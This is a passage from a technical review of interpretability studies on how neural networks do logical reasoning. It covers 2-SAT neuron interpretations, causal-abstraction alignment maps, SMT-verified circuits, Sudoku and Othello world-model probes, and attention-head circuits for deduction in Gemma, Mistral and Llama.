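Palumbo and colleagues tested two interpretations of the 34 neurons. The first describes each neuron with a decision tree, which can include exceptions such as "active if assignment A satisfies the formula, unless B does too". The second uses a simpler list of assignments for each neuron, any of which is enough to activate it. For equivalence, the error bound was 0.182 with the decision trees and 0.309 with the lists.

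These bounds are high partly because the axiom requires the whole state to match, so a formula counts as a failure if even one of the 34 neurons is wrong. If errors in different neurons were independent, 0.182 would correspond to an error rate of about 0.6% per neuron, and 0.309 to about 1.1%. Even so, each interpretation fails to give the network's exact state on a large minority of formulas.

The simpler lists nevertheless did better when they replaced the component, which is possible because of the final "or". Suppose a neuron responds to the assignment true, false, true, except when false, true, false also works. Both assignments satisfy the three-clause formula above, so the neuron stays off. The tree predicts this correctly, while the list predicts that the neuron is on. But the formula is satisfiable, so the extra active neuron doesn't change the answer.

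A missing assignment is more serious. Together, the simple lists cover all 32 assignments, so they form a correct solver, which agrees with a network that is nearly always right. The decision trees never use two assignments (true, false, true, false, false and true, true, true, false, true) as a reason for a neuron to be active. If one of these is the only assignment that satisfies a formula, the trees activate no neuron, and the "or" gives the wrong answer. Such formulas need not be rare. A clause with two different variables rules out a quarter of all assignments, so ten random clauses leave an average of 32 × (3/4)¹⁰, or about 1.8 assignments.

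Replaceability thus favours an interpretation that solves the problem correctly, even if it simplifies what the neurons do. The trees are better for predicting the network's internal states, and the lists are better for briefly describing why the answers are right.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

All these tests depend on a translation between vectors and symbols. If the translation is too powerful, it can do the reasoning itself, as an overly complex probe can. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves the extent of this problem for causal abstraction, a related framework. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger and colleagues, 2023) develops that framework as a common language for mechanistic interpretability.

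In causal abstraction, the researcher writes an algorithm as a graph of variables and looks for each variable in the network. An invertible function φ, called an alignment map, re-expresses a layer's vector in new coordinates and assigns some of them to a variable. The researcher replaces those coordinates with their values from another input, applies the inverse of φ, and runs the rest of the network. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these tests in which the answer changes as it would in the algorithm after the same replacement.

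Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be any invertible function, a perfect map exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it. The proof needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Each layer gives different inputs different vectors, so no information about the input disappears.
- At each layer, every possible answer has some vector that leads to it.
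- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

In the 2-SAT model, such a map could support the false claim that the network follows chains of rules. Since each formula has its own vector, φ could in principle identify the formula, run the chain-following algorithm, and write an intermediate result into one coordinate. After that coordinate is replaced, the inverse of φ could select a vector that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires. Every intervention would then succeed, even though φ followed the chains rather than the network.

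Their experiments suggest that this also happens in practice. They used reversible neural networks as flexible maps and tested them on Pythia, a family of openly available language models, using the task of completing the sentence about Mary and John. The algorithm they tested has one internal variable, which records the order in which the names appear. The maps aligned this algorithm with untrained networks with random weights at 100% accuracy, and less accurately with trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters that could not do the task. For the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000.

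The simplest restriction is to allow only linear maps. On the 410-million-parameter model, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as the model's performance did and came close to 100% only at the end of training. But this restriction assumes that networks encode information linearly, which may be false for some variables. In a small network that compares pairs of inputs, linear maps were much worse at finding the relevant variables in the third layer, while flexible maps found them in every layer. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the language model itself, so even linear maps may learn part of the task. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how complex φ may be, which is the dilemma in their title.

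Another way to restrict the maps is to test them on unfamiliar material. The flexible maps for the Mary and John task scored poorly on sentences with names that were not in their training data. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, and finding one that works on new names is much harder. Running the same procedure on a network with random weights is also a useful control, since a high score there can't come from anything the network has learned.

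The interpretations of neurons in the 2-SAT model leave less room for this kind of error, because each concerns only whether a single neuron is active. Sutter and colleagues' least flexible map uses the neurons directly, and it usually gave the lowest scores in their experiments. Vompa and Tammet limited their alignment in a similar way by using rotations. Both restrictions make a good score harder to get by accident, though neither proves that an interpretation is right.

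### Explanations that a solver can prove or refute

Even with suitable maps, checking the axioms only estimates how often an interpretation fails. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, replaced such estimates with proofs for a few very small circuits. He used an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions has a solution. To test the claim that a circuit agrees with a simple program, he had the solver search a declared set of inputs, D, for one on which they disagree. Any such input is a counterexample, and if the solver proves that there are none, the claim holds for every input in D.

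With C as the circuit, P as the program, and C(x) as the circuit's choice between the candidate answers, he checks four properties:

- **Functional equivalence:** C(x) = P(x) for every x in D.
- **Edge necessity:** for every connection in the circuit, there is an input in D on which deleting it changes C(x).
- **Invariance:** C(x) = C(x′) whenever x and x′ differ only in ways that should not affect the task, such as the quoted text when the task is to close a quotation.
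- **Robustness:** C(x) stays the same if every number in the circuit's final vector changes by at most ε. Here ε is the size of a disturbance and not a rate of errors.

He first trained a transformer with about 8,000 parameters to close quotations with the right kind of quotation mark and to match square or curly brackets. Each task has 128 possible inputs. The solver verified all four properties for a quotation circuit with three connections and a bracket circuit with six, with ε = 0.01. When he retrained the network, the solver could not establish robustness for half of the inputs, although he found no actual errors. The cause was normalisation, which rescales vectors between the network's other operations, and a network retrained without it passed.

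### Building a circuit that a solver can check

Standard transformers are hard for these solvers because attention multiplies variables together, and softmax and normalisation add more nonlinear operations. Somani therefore modified a model the size of GPT-2 small, replacing softmax with sparsemax, which can give positions a weight of exactly zero, and using simpler neurons made of two straight-line pieces. He then fine-tuned it so that he could remove all 25 normalisation steps. Removing them raised the loss on web text by only 0.0087, and all the changes together raised it by 0.0716, from 3.1340 to 3.2056.

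Somani then searched this model for small circuits that gave exactly the right answers. The circuits he found kept failing on a few new prompts. A quotation circuit with 17 connections got one of 512 prompts wrong, and the bracket circuit was exact only when he kept all 144 attention heads. The two tasks require almost the same operation, so this difference comes from how the model distributes the work rather than from their difficulty.

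He eventually built a circuit instead of finding one. For the quotation task, he replaced two attention heads with short programs that choose positions by their tokens and order. He had earlier fine-tuned the whole model around such programs, but it still solved the task when they were removed. In the final version, he trained only the weights that carry the programs' inputs and outputs and froze the rest. Any change from this training disappears when the programs are removed, so training cannot teach the model a new way to solve the task without them.

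One program turned out to be unnecessary. The final circuit runs from the token vectors through the first feed-forward layer and the remaining program to the output. On a fixed set of 1,280 prompts, it satisfied all four properties:

- It gave the right answer on every prompt, whatever the quoted text.
- Deleting any one of its three connections changed the answer on 640 prompts.
- It was robust at ε = 0.01, and the smallest safe disturbance for any prompt was 0.01515.

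The last figure comes from a short formula. If m is the lead of the correct quotation mark's score over the other's, and u and u′ are the weights that produce the two scores from the final vector, the answer is safe against any disturbance smaller than

m / ‖u − u′‖₁

where ‖u − u′‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between the weights. A lead of 0.5 and a sum of 25, for instance, would allow a disturbance of up to 0.02 in every number at once.

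The whole check took 67 seconds. The modified model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 25.57, compared with 24.67 for the version without the programs.

These proofs are about the circuit Somani built, and they don't show that the original model closed quotations this way. When he removed both original heads, the model still answered 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts correctly, so it had another route to the answer, which the rebuilt model still has. The proofs also cover only the declared prompts, and the circuit fails on an input the solver found outside that set.

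Somani also used the solver to test explanations of existing circuits without changing them. He trained a small network to imitate a circuit's decisions and used the solver to compare this network with a proposed program. For a bracket-counting circuit, the program agreed on every input in the declared set. For a quotation circuit, the program had matched all the examples used to select it, but the solver found a three-token input for which the program produced a double quotation mark and the circuit a single one.

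The 2-SAT model has too many possible prompts to check one at a time. Five variables allow 40 clauses with two distinct variables each, so there are about 10¹⁶ lists of ten clauses. A proof would have to cover many formulas at once, which would reintroduce the products of variables that Somani's programs avoid.

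## A transformer trained on Sudoku solving traces

Palumbo and colleagues' tests all start from symbols that the researcher chooses. If a network organises its information around other symbols, a probe for the chosen ones can fail even though the network has all the information it needs. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) encountered this problem with a transformer that solves Sudoku, described in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*.

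A Sudoku is a 9×9 grid with some digits, called clues, already in place. The solver has to fill the remaining cells so that every row, every column and each of the nine 3×3 boxes contains the digits 1 to 9 exactly once. A digit is a candidate for an empty cell if it does not yet occur in the cell's row, column or box. A cell with only one candidate is a naked single. A hidden single is a digit with only one possible place left in some row, column or box. In both cases, the solver can place the digit without guessing. When there are no naked or hidden singles, a simple solver guesses a digit and backtracks if the guess leads to a contradiction.

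### Learning from a solver's steps

The network has eight layers with eight attention heads each, vectors of 576 numbers, and 3,456 neurons in each feed-forward layer. In *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) had used the same architecture, with 42 million parameters, to study how the order of the written solution matters. The network solved 7.2% of puzzles when its training data listed the cells from top left to bottom right, and 87.18% when the data listed them in the order a solver had filled them. Tracking five partial solutions at once instead of one raised the second figure to 94.21%. They used only puzzles that a solver could finish without guessing.

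Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos (2025), in *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error*, added guesses and backtracking to the training data and reached 98.9% accuracy on randomly generated puzzles. They did this with a standard transformer, although Sudoku is a popular test for new architectures such as STRAT.

Kniazev and Fijalkow also trained their network on traces with backtracking. Each possible placement, such as "9 in row 3, column 5", is a single token, so there are 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 placement tokens. A few more tokens mark the end of the clues, the start of a guess, the return from a failed guess, and success. The solver that produced the traces wrote down all naked singles first, then hidden singles, and guessed only when it ran out of both. It chose at random among equally good moves, so the network could not rely on a fixed order. After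 training on 2.7 million puzzles, the network completed 97.5% of 150,000 held-out grids.

The input tokens do not encode the structure of the grid, such as which placements share a row or a box, so the network had to learn it from the traces.

### One cell, seen from its row, column and box

Kniazev and Fijalkow trained linear probes on the vector at the token that ends the clues, where the network has read the whole puzzle and is about to make its first move.

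| What the probes predict | Probes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which digit is in this cell? | 81 | accuracy levels off at about 80% |
| Is this digit a candidate for this cell? | 729 | near-perfect in the middle layers, worse in the last |
| Is this digit in this row, column or box? | 243 | near-perfect from layer 4 onward |

The 80% figure is odd because the clues state outright which digit is in which cell. An analyst who used only these probes might have concluded that the network does not represent the board accurately.

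A single cell shows why the other probes do better. In one of the test puzzles, the cell in row 2, column 6 is empty. Its row contains 1 and 6, its column contains 2, 3, 4 and 5, and its box contains 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. For any digit, let r, c and b be 1 if the digit is in the cell's row, column and box respectively, and 0 if it is not. The score

½ − (r + c + b)

is positive only when the digit is missing from all three. It is ½ for 8, −½ for 6 (which is in the row) and −1½ for 1 (which is in the row and the box). Only 8 has a positive score, so the cell is a naked single. The score is a weighted sum plus a constant, which is exactly what a linear probe can compute.

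These facts do not determine which digit is in each filled cell. If a board has 5s in row 1, column 1 and row 4, column 2, and 6s in row 1, column 2 and row 4, column 1, swapping the 5s and 6s in those four cells leaves both digits in the same rows, columns and boxes. All 243 facts stay the same, so no probe, linear or not, could distinguish the two boards using those facts alone. The candidates for every empty cell also stay the same, so a network does not need to represent the difference to choose its next move.

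The 80% probably reflects indirect evidence. The digit in a filled cell always appears in that cell's row, column and box, and early in a puzzle few other digits appear in all three.

The candidate probes also support this. Each probe is a direction in vector space, and Kniazev and Fijalkow compared the directions for the same digit in different cells. If each candidate direction is the sum of a row, a column and a box direction, all perpendicular and equally long, the cosine similarity should be 1/3 for two cells that share one of these and 2/3 for two cells that share two. At layer 6, the averages were between 0.33 and 0.34 for cells that share only a row, a column or a box, about 0.65 for cells that share a box and also a row or column, and −0.02 for cells that share none of them.

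The directions also stay the same while the network fills in the grid. Probes trained at the end of the clues still separated candidate digits from non-candidates almost perfectly at later steps, at least in layers 4 to 7. Their yes-or-no classifications became less accurate, but only because the cutoff was set when a digit was a candidate in about 40% of cases, and this fell to about 10% after 30 steps.

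### Removing a digit from the candidates

To find out whether the network uses these directions, Kniazev and Fijalkow changed its vectors during a run:

h′ = h − αw

Here h is the vector after a chosen layer, w is the probe's direction for "this digit is still missing from this row, column or box", and α sets the size of the change. Subtracting w should make the network treat the digit as already used.

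Making this change after layer 4 lowered the average logit of the original prediction from 16.8 to −7.9. The network's top prediction changed in more than 99% of cases, and in 73% of cases the new one was a valid placement on the original board. The 99% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a large enough change in almost any direction might alter the top prediction. Intervening before the first layer, where the probes are less accurate, changed the top prediction nearly as often. The drop in the logit is stronger evidence, because it was largest after layer 4, where the row, column and box facts first become fully readable.

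The effect is more specific in the puzzle with the naked single 8. Before the change, the network gave "8 in row 2, column 6" a probability of almost 1. Subtracting the direction for 8 in row 2 moved most of that probability to other digits in the same cell. This suggests that the network selects the cell and the digit through partly separate computations.

### Heads that rule digits out

Several attention heads in the middle layers each specialise in one region of the grid. One head in layer 4, for example, attends to placements in columns 4 to 6. Kniazev and Fijalkow multiplied its output by the unembedding matrix to see how it changes the logit for each possible placement. If a column already contains a digit, the head lowers the logits for that digit throughout the column and slightly raises them in the two neighbouring columns. If the digit is missing, the head raises its logits throughout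 the column.

They then replaced the outputs of three such heads with their averages over 1,280 puzzles and measured the logits of illegal placements, which repeat a digit already in the region.

| Head | Region | Change in its own region | Change in a comparison region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 6 | columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| Layer 5, head 8 | rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| Layer 6, head 3 | box 5 | +0.94 | −0.11 |

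Removing the head raised the logits of illegal digits in its own region and slightly lowered them elsewhere. These effects are specific but small compared with a typical winning logit of about 17, so no single head enforces a Sudoku rule. The analysis covers what these heads write, but not how their queries and keys select the right placements.

### Ninety-one neurons for naked singles

By the time the vector reaches the last feed-forward layer, the network has usually determined which digit belongs in a naked single, but it still has to pick that cell over all the others. Kniazev and Fijalkow applied the logit lens at this point to about 1.07 million naked singles, and the correct digit ranked first among the nine for its cell in 98.77% of them.

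A small group of neurons in the last layer identifies cells with exactly one candidate. For every pair of a neuron and a cell, the researchers compared the neuron's average activation when the cell has one candidate with its highest average for any other number of candidates. Most differences were close to zero, but 91 neurons had clearly larger ones. Of the grid's 81 cells, 71 have one such neuron each and the other 10 have two each.

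When such a neuron fires, it raises the logits of all nine digits in its cell by nearly the same amount, whichever digit is right, and leaves other cells almost unchanged. Suppose the logit for 8 is 5 higher than those for the other digits in its cell, but placements in other cells score just as high. Adding 10 to all nine logits in the cell keeps the lead of 5 and raises the 8 far above every placement elsewhere.

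To test this, Kniazev and Fijalkow took 1,000 boards with two naked singles and set the neurons for the cell that the network was about to fill to their average activation. The logit of the correct digit fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the logit of the other naked single rose by 0.66. The network moved on to the other cell. (The neurons' output weights suggest a boost of only 3.0, probably because that figure is for one unit of activation and these neurons fire more strongly.)

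This division of labour fits an earlier result from Shah and colleagues. Their network filled 94.23% of cells correctly on its own and 99.02% when a solver told it which cell to fill next, so finding the cell was the harder part. They also compared the solver's candidates for a given cell with the same number of the network's highest-ranked digits. The two sets overlapped by 93% with 35 cells filled and by 99% with 75. This overlap shows what the network can output about a cell, but not how it stores the information.

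The naked-single neurons are easier to read than those in the 2-SAT network because each is dedicated to a single cell. The layer has 3,456 neurons for 81 cells, which is enough for this.

### Choosing the right unit to probe

Research on the board game Othello had already shown how the choice of labels can hide a representation. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board and flip any line of the opponent's discs that they enclose. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer to continue lists of moves with legal ones. Linear probes for whether a square was black, white or empty had an error rate above 20% at every layer. Nonlinear probes reduced it to 1.7%, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

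Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, replaced the colour labels with "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, compared with 75% for the colours. If m is 1 for a disc of the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and t is 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's, then the disc's colour is m × t, which a weighted sum of m and t can't compute. Adding the new directions to the network's vectors also changed its moves as expected. When a disc was flipped this way, the network's predicted legal moves contained an average of 0.10 errors for the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found the board layout in seven language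 models trained on the game.

The Othello network still represents its board square by square, which fits the rules of the game. Whether a move is legal depends on whose discs occupy which squares along a line, so exchanging two discs can change that. In Sudoku, swapping the 5s and 6s does not affect the next move. In both games, the readable facts are the ones that the next move depends on, so the rules of a task are a good place to look for labels.

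The rules help less with ordinary text. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. Their first attempts with probes and patching made little progress, and they later realised they had been probing for quantities the model does not represent cleanly. They found better quantities with a method that breaks vectors into features without using labels.

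A successful probe can also mislead. Gurnee and colleagues could predict the number of characters in the current line almost perfectly with a linear probe, although the model represents that number along a curve in six dimensions. Someone who tried only the 729 candidate probes on the Sudoku network would have found them near-perfect and might have concluded that the network represented 729 separate facts. Only the similarities of 1/3 and 2/3 between the probes' directions pointed to the smaller set of 243.

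### Guesses and backtracking

The naked-single circuit explains the network's most common type of move. Kniazev and Fijalkow did not trace a matching circuit for hidden singles. They studied one architecture on one kind of puzzle, and always trained it on traces with backtracking.

How the network backtracks is largely unknown. When it abandons a guess, the placements that followed from the guess stay in the text, so the heads that collect the digits of a row would somehow have to exclude them. In one puzzle, the network guessed 5 in row 6, column 7, reached a contradiction and returned to the earlier board state. Before it guessed again, the probe nevertheless indicated that 5 was no longer a candidate in column 7. Once the network had placed a 1 in the cell instead, the probe again indicated 5 as a candidate in the column. The network seems to have temporarily ruled out 5 to avoid repeating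 the failed guess, but this preliminary observation comes from a single example, and the mechanism is unknown.

The model's high accuracy on whole grids is weak evidence of this ability, because solving Sudoku rarely requires much of it. Giannoulis and colleagues found that 99.8% of random puzzles can be solved with simple rules after at most one well-chosen guess.

In *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) found that abandoned steps can influence the decisions of transformers trained on full solver traces for other search problems, including 3-SAT and graph colouring. Whether to backtrack should depend only on the current state, but their standard network could decide differently depending on how it had reached that state. An attention mask that hides all earlier decision steps removed the difference. The mask relies on each new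 step restating the current state, which the Sudoku traces don't do. The Sudoku network has to reconstruct the board from its whole history, so the mask would hide placements it still needs.

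## Circuits for a small logic problem in Mistral and Gemma

The Sudoku network learned only from a solver's traces, whereas a language model learns from all kinds of text, so any logic it learns shares weights with everything else it learns. Training on logic alone might therefore give a more readable mechanism. In *A Implies B*, Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) studied both cases with the same family of small logic problems. They traced how three pretrained models, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B (the last number is the size in billions of parameters), begin a proof, and compared them with three-layer transformers trained only on such problems.

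### Two rules, three facts and a question

Each problem has five variables. In one example, the rules are "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", the facts are that A and D are true and B is false, and the model must find the value of C. It should answer with a minimal proof that states the relevant fact (A is true), then the rule, then the value of C. Written as definite clauses, "A or B implies C" becomes "C if A" and "C if B", a pair that Phan and Yamamoto's backward-chaining layer could not handle. In other problems, "and" replaces "or", or the model must find the value of E, which depends on D alone. If the facts don't establish the value of the queried variable, the right answer is "undetermined".

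The prompts began with a few solved examples. On the "or" problems, Gemma-2-9B wrote a correct proof about 83% of the time. Mistral-7B was right on 96% of questions about E but only 70% of questions about C. Both models did worse with "and", so the researchers analysed them only on "or". They tested Gemma-2-27B on both versions and report 86% accuracy, although they describe its accuracy as nearly perfect in the appendix.

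The analysis focuses on the first token of the proof, which is "A" in the example. Before writing it, a model has to work out which rule concludes C, which facts that rule needs, and which of those facts determines the answer. On the "or" problems, every incorrect proof began with the wrong token.

### From the question to the first token

To find the heads involved, Hong and colleagues made pairs of prompts that differ only in the variable at the end of the question. Asking about E instead of C changes the right first token from A to D. They overwrote one head's output on the original prompt with its output on the altered prompt and computed

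(Δ_patched − Δ_original)/(Δ_altered − Δ_original)

where Δ is the logit of the altered prompt's answer minus the logit of the original's. If Δ is −6 on the original prompt, 6 on the altered one and −3 after the patch, the score is 3/12, or 0.25. A score of 1 would mean that one head had changed the preference completely. They also patched the heads' queries, keys and values separately, to see which of these carried the effect.

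In Gemma-2-9B, 13 attention heads from four families stood out. The feed-forward layers mostly scored below 0.1. The table shows where one representative head from each family attends, as an average share of its attention to the problem itself, excluding the solved examples.

| Family | Heads | Where it acts | Representative head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | 4 | the variable in the question | layer 19: over 85% on the conclusion of the relevant rule |
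| Rule-moving | 3 | the colon before the answer | layer 23: about 50% on the variable in the question |
| Fact-processing | 4 | the colon | layer 26: about 60% on the relevant fact |
| Decision | 2 | the colon | layer 30: about 80% on the correct first token |

In the example, the head in layer 19 attends from the final C of the question to the C in "A or B implies C" and stores information about that rule at the question. The head in layer 23 moves this information to the colon, where the model produces its first token. Patching this head's values had a large effect but patching its queries and keys did not, so it always attends to the same place and only the content it moves depends on the question. The head in layer 26 then attends mainly to the statement that A is true. When the model answers correctly, the head in layer 30 attends to A itself.

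This is one step of backward chaining. The deduction heads in the tree network repeat a similar lookup in successive layers. Each of those heads does the whole lookup, whereas Gemma divides it among several kinds of head.

Mistral-7B has the same four families of attention heads. Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B also reuse their rule-locating and decision heads when they write out the rule in the next part of the proof. Gemma-2-27B has additional heads that attend to the word "and" or "or" in the relevant rule. Some of its fact-processing heads also affect the output directly, without going through the decision heads. The researchers had less computing power for this model and analysed it less thoroughly.

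### Are thirteen heads enough?

Patching one head at a time shows which heads matter, but not whether they are enough to produce the right answer. To test this, Hong and colleagues let the heads in the circuit run normally and held all the others at their outputs from the other prompt in the pair. The table gives the resulting logit difference as a fraction of the unaltered model's. A value of 1 means the model favours the right answer as strongly as usual, and −1 means it favours the other prompt's answer just as strongly.

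| Heads that run normally | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| The whole circuit | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| The circuit without rule-locating heads | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| The circuit without rule-moving heads | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| The circuit without fact-processing heads | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| The circuit without decision heads | −1.11 | −0.89 |

They also checked the roles of individual families of heads with more specific changes to the prompt. Swapping the order of the two rules does not change the answer, but it should misdirect a head that relies on a rule's position. When they patched keys from the swapped prompt into the rule section, the keys of the rule-locating heads had the largest effects. Making A false and B true changes the first token from A to B. In Mistral, only one group of keys in the fact section had a substantial effect after this change, with a score of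 about 0.34. Two of the fact-processing heads use those keys. With the same test in Gemma-2-9B, they also found a head in layer 23 that is outside the circuit. It reliably locates the relevant fact for questions about E but not for questions about C.

The circuit covers only the part of the computation that depends on the question. The sufficiency test did not constrain the feed-forward layers, and the researchers acknowledge that earlier layers may do much of the processing of the rules and facts before the circuit begins.

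This also weakens the paper's conclusion that the models' reasoning is "lazy", which is based on the circuit mostly becoming active after the question. A token in these models can't draw on later tokens, so changing the question changes none of the vectors before it. A search based on such changes could not have found heads that process the rules and facts before the question.

### Three layers trained on nothing else

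The small transformers solved a longer version of the problem, in which each chain has an extra rule. For example, A implies F, B implies G, and "F or G" implies C, while D implies H and H implies E. The networks had no feed-forward layers and trained on two million problems that used special tokens to mark the rules, facts and question. The smallest network to answer every test problem correctly had three layers with three attention heads each.

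In this network, the second layer determines whether the question is about the straight chain (from D to E) or the branched one (from A and B to C). It records the result as a direction in the vector at the question's variable. For the straight chain, the third-layer heads put over 90% of their attention on that position, where the first token of the proof is already encoded. A linear probe could read the token there with over 97% accuracy.

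For the branched chain, the heads attend to the rules and facts, with less than 5% of the attention going to the question. After two layers, the vector at the answer position contains only a rough answer. A probe can decode a true variable from it if the operator is "or", and a false variable if the operator is "and", but this variable may belong to the wrong chain. Two third-layer heads then identify the two variables that begin the branched chain. The network could get the answer by choosing the one whose truth value matches the operator, but Hong and colleagues say they have not fully confirmed this step.

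They tested the direction by averaging the second layer's output over 1,000 straight-chain problems and subtracting this vector in 500 new ones. The network then gave the correct first token for the branched chain, although the question was about the straight one. In the reverse test, adding the vector in branched-chain problems moved over 95% of the third layer's attention to the question, but more than 90% of the answers were not the correct start of the straight chain. That answer was probably not available to copy, since no probe could read it with more than 32.7% accuracy when the question was about the branched chain.

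The researchers conclude that the small network is less modular than the language models, because it mixes the processing of facts with the preparation of the answer. It is still no harder to read, since subtracting a single vector switches it from one chain to the other and probes recover several of its intermediate results. The account of the language models relies mainly on attention patterns and patching.

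The comparison also doesn't show that pretraining causes the separation into families. The small network has no feed-forward layers, and it differs from the language models in size, training data, chain length and problem format. The researchers also did not measure modularity on a common scale. Depth alone may explain much of the difference. If each of four families depends on the output of the one before, the circuit needs at least four attention layers, and the small network has three. The experiment does show that training on logic alone, even to perfect accuracy, doesn't guarantee a separate component for each logical step.

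### Variables in place of words

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found a similar division of labour in Llama3-70B, on a task where the model must infer a rule instead of applying a given one. The prompt contains two complete patterns and an incomplete one, such as "lamp river lamp", "stone cup stone" and "fish door". The rule here is ABA, so the next word is "fish". In other prompts the rule is ABB. The words are arbitrary, so associations between them don't help. The model was right 95% of the time.

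The researchers describe three stages:

- **Symbol abstraction.** Heads in early layers compare the words within each complete pattern. At the second "lamp", they attend to the first "lamp" and copy its place in the pattern, which marks the word as an instance of A.
- **Symbolic induction.** Heads in intermediate layers act at the end of the prompt. They attend to the last word of each complete pattern and predict that the next item is also an A.
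- **Retrieval.** Heads in later layers find the word that has the role A in the incomplete pattern and copy it, which gives "fish".

The patching experiment tests whether a head carries a word or the word's role in the pattern. The second prompt is "river lamp lamp", "cup stone stone" and "door fish". Its rule is ABB, so the answer is again "fish", and each complete pattern ends with the same word as before. Copying a head's output from this prompt into the first should change nothing if the head carries only the word, but should make the model apply ABB and answer "door" if the head carries the role. Patching the heads in the first two stages pushed the output towards "door". To find the retrieval heads, the researchers kept the rule the same and swapped the two words of the incomplete pattern.

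Removing the highest-scoring heads from any of the three stages quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. When the researchers instead removed the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all of them to get the same effect. The abstraction is imperfect because the outputs of the heads in the first two stages still contain some information about the particular words. The symbolic induction heads are mostly the same heads that produce "function vectors", which represent a task the model has inferred from examples (the correlation between the two scores is 0.82). They are largely different from ordinary induction heads (correlation 0.13).

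In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) varied the training data and architecture separately, which the comparison in *A Implies B* did not do. They trained transformers with the configuration of GPT-2 small from scratch on similar patterns. Three heads in the first layer behaved like Llama's symbol abstraction heads, but symbolic induction and retrieval heads did not appear. Instead, the network stored the two words of the incomplete pattern in separate subspaces. The following layers rotated these subspaces, depending on the rule, until the output could read the right word.

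To measure how much a network relies on abstract roles, they averaged its vectors at the third word of the complete pattern, separately for ABA and ABB, and added the difference between the two averages to the vectors in a new prompt. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the network then gives the opposite rule's answer.

| What varied | Less diverse data | Flip rate | More diverse data | Flip rate |
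|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Vocabulary | 50 words | 0% | 500 words | close to 100% |
| Rules (vocabulary of 100 words) | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Words that occur in only one role | all | near 0% | none | 98% |

With only 200 examples, the network did not learn the task. But networks trained on words with fixed roles were almost perfect on new problems of the same kind, even when the flip rate was near zero, so their accuracy did not show that they relied on the words themselves. With a vocabulary of 100 words, these networks failed when Li and Webb reversed the roles. Some networks with small vocabularies developed a high flip rate if training continued long after they had learned the task.

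Architecture mattered much less. A plain feed-forward network without attention reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, although it took about twice as long to train as the transformer. It is unknown how this network implements the roles, so the flip rate can show that a network uses an abstract variable without showing how. If these results carry over to deduction, variety in the training data may matter more than whether the data consist only of logic.

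### Heads behind a written derivation

*A Implies B* mostly examines the first token of the proof. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, by Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, examines choices throughout a longer derivation. The prompts contain solved examples in symbolic notation, where each step lists the facts it uses, the rule it applies and the new fact. The researchers fed models correct derivations and found that the models were least confident when picking a premise, deciding whether the step needed another premise, or choosing a rule.

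For each of these three decisions, the researchers changed a fact or rule so that a different choice became correct, then patched attention heads between the two versions. Patching about 3% of the heads (30 of 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B) restored nearly all of the original preference when the decision was about a premise or rule, and roughly 60–85% when it was about stopping. Patching in the opposite direction largely removed the preference. The heads that read the facts and rules usually had weaker effects, probably because several of them carry the same information.

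The order of the layers also differs from the order of the text. In the written steps, the premise comes before the rule. In the models, the heads that match rule conditions are in earlier layers than those that select the rule, and the heads that control when to stop selecting premises are in even later layers.

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue then set the outputs of the main heads for all three decisions to zero, again about 3% of all heads. On their own problems, the share of correct steps fell almost to zero, while removing random heads from the same layers did much less damage. The accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 fell to 35.0% on PrOntoQA and 41.0% on ProofWriter, another set of logic questions in English. The damaged models still followed the required format, but their steps no longer made sense, so a correctly formatted derivation is poor evidence that these heads are working.

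Removing these heads also lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, though by less, so the heads are not used only for deduction. Setting their outputs to zero can give later layers inputs unlike any they normally receive, which may account for part of the damage.

### Validity that a model encodes but does not report

A model may encode whether an argument is valid and still answer badly. In an extreme example from *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, judged whether conclusions followed from their premises. It answered "yes" in all 1,200 trials, half of which called for "no", so it scored 50%. A probe trained on the model's vectors at the answer token classified 89.8% of the same trials correctly, even though the test arguments had structures not in its training data.

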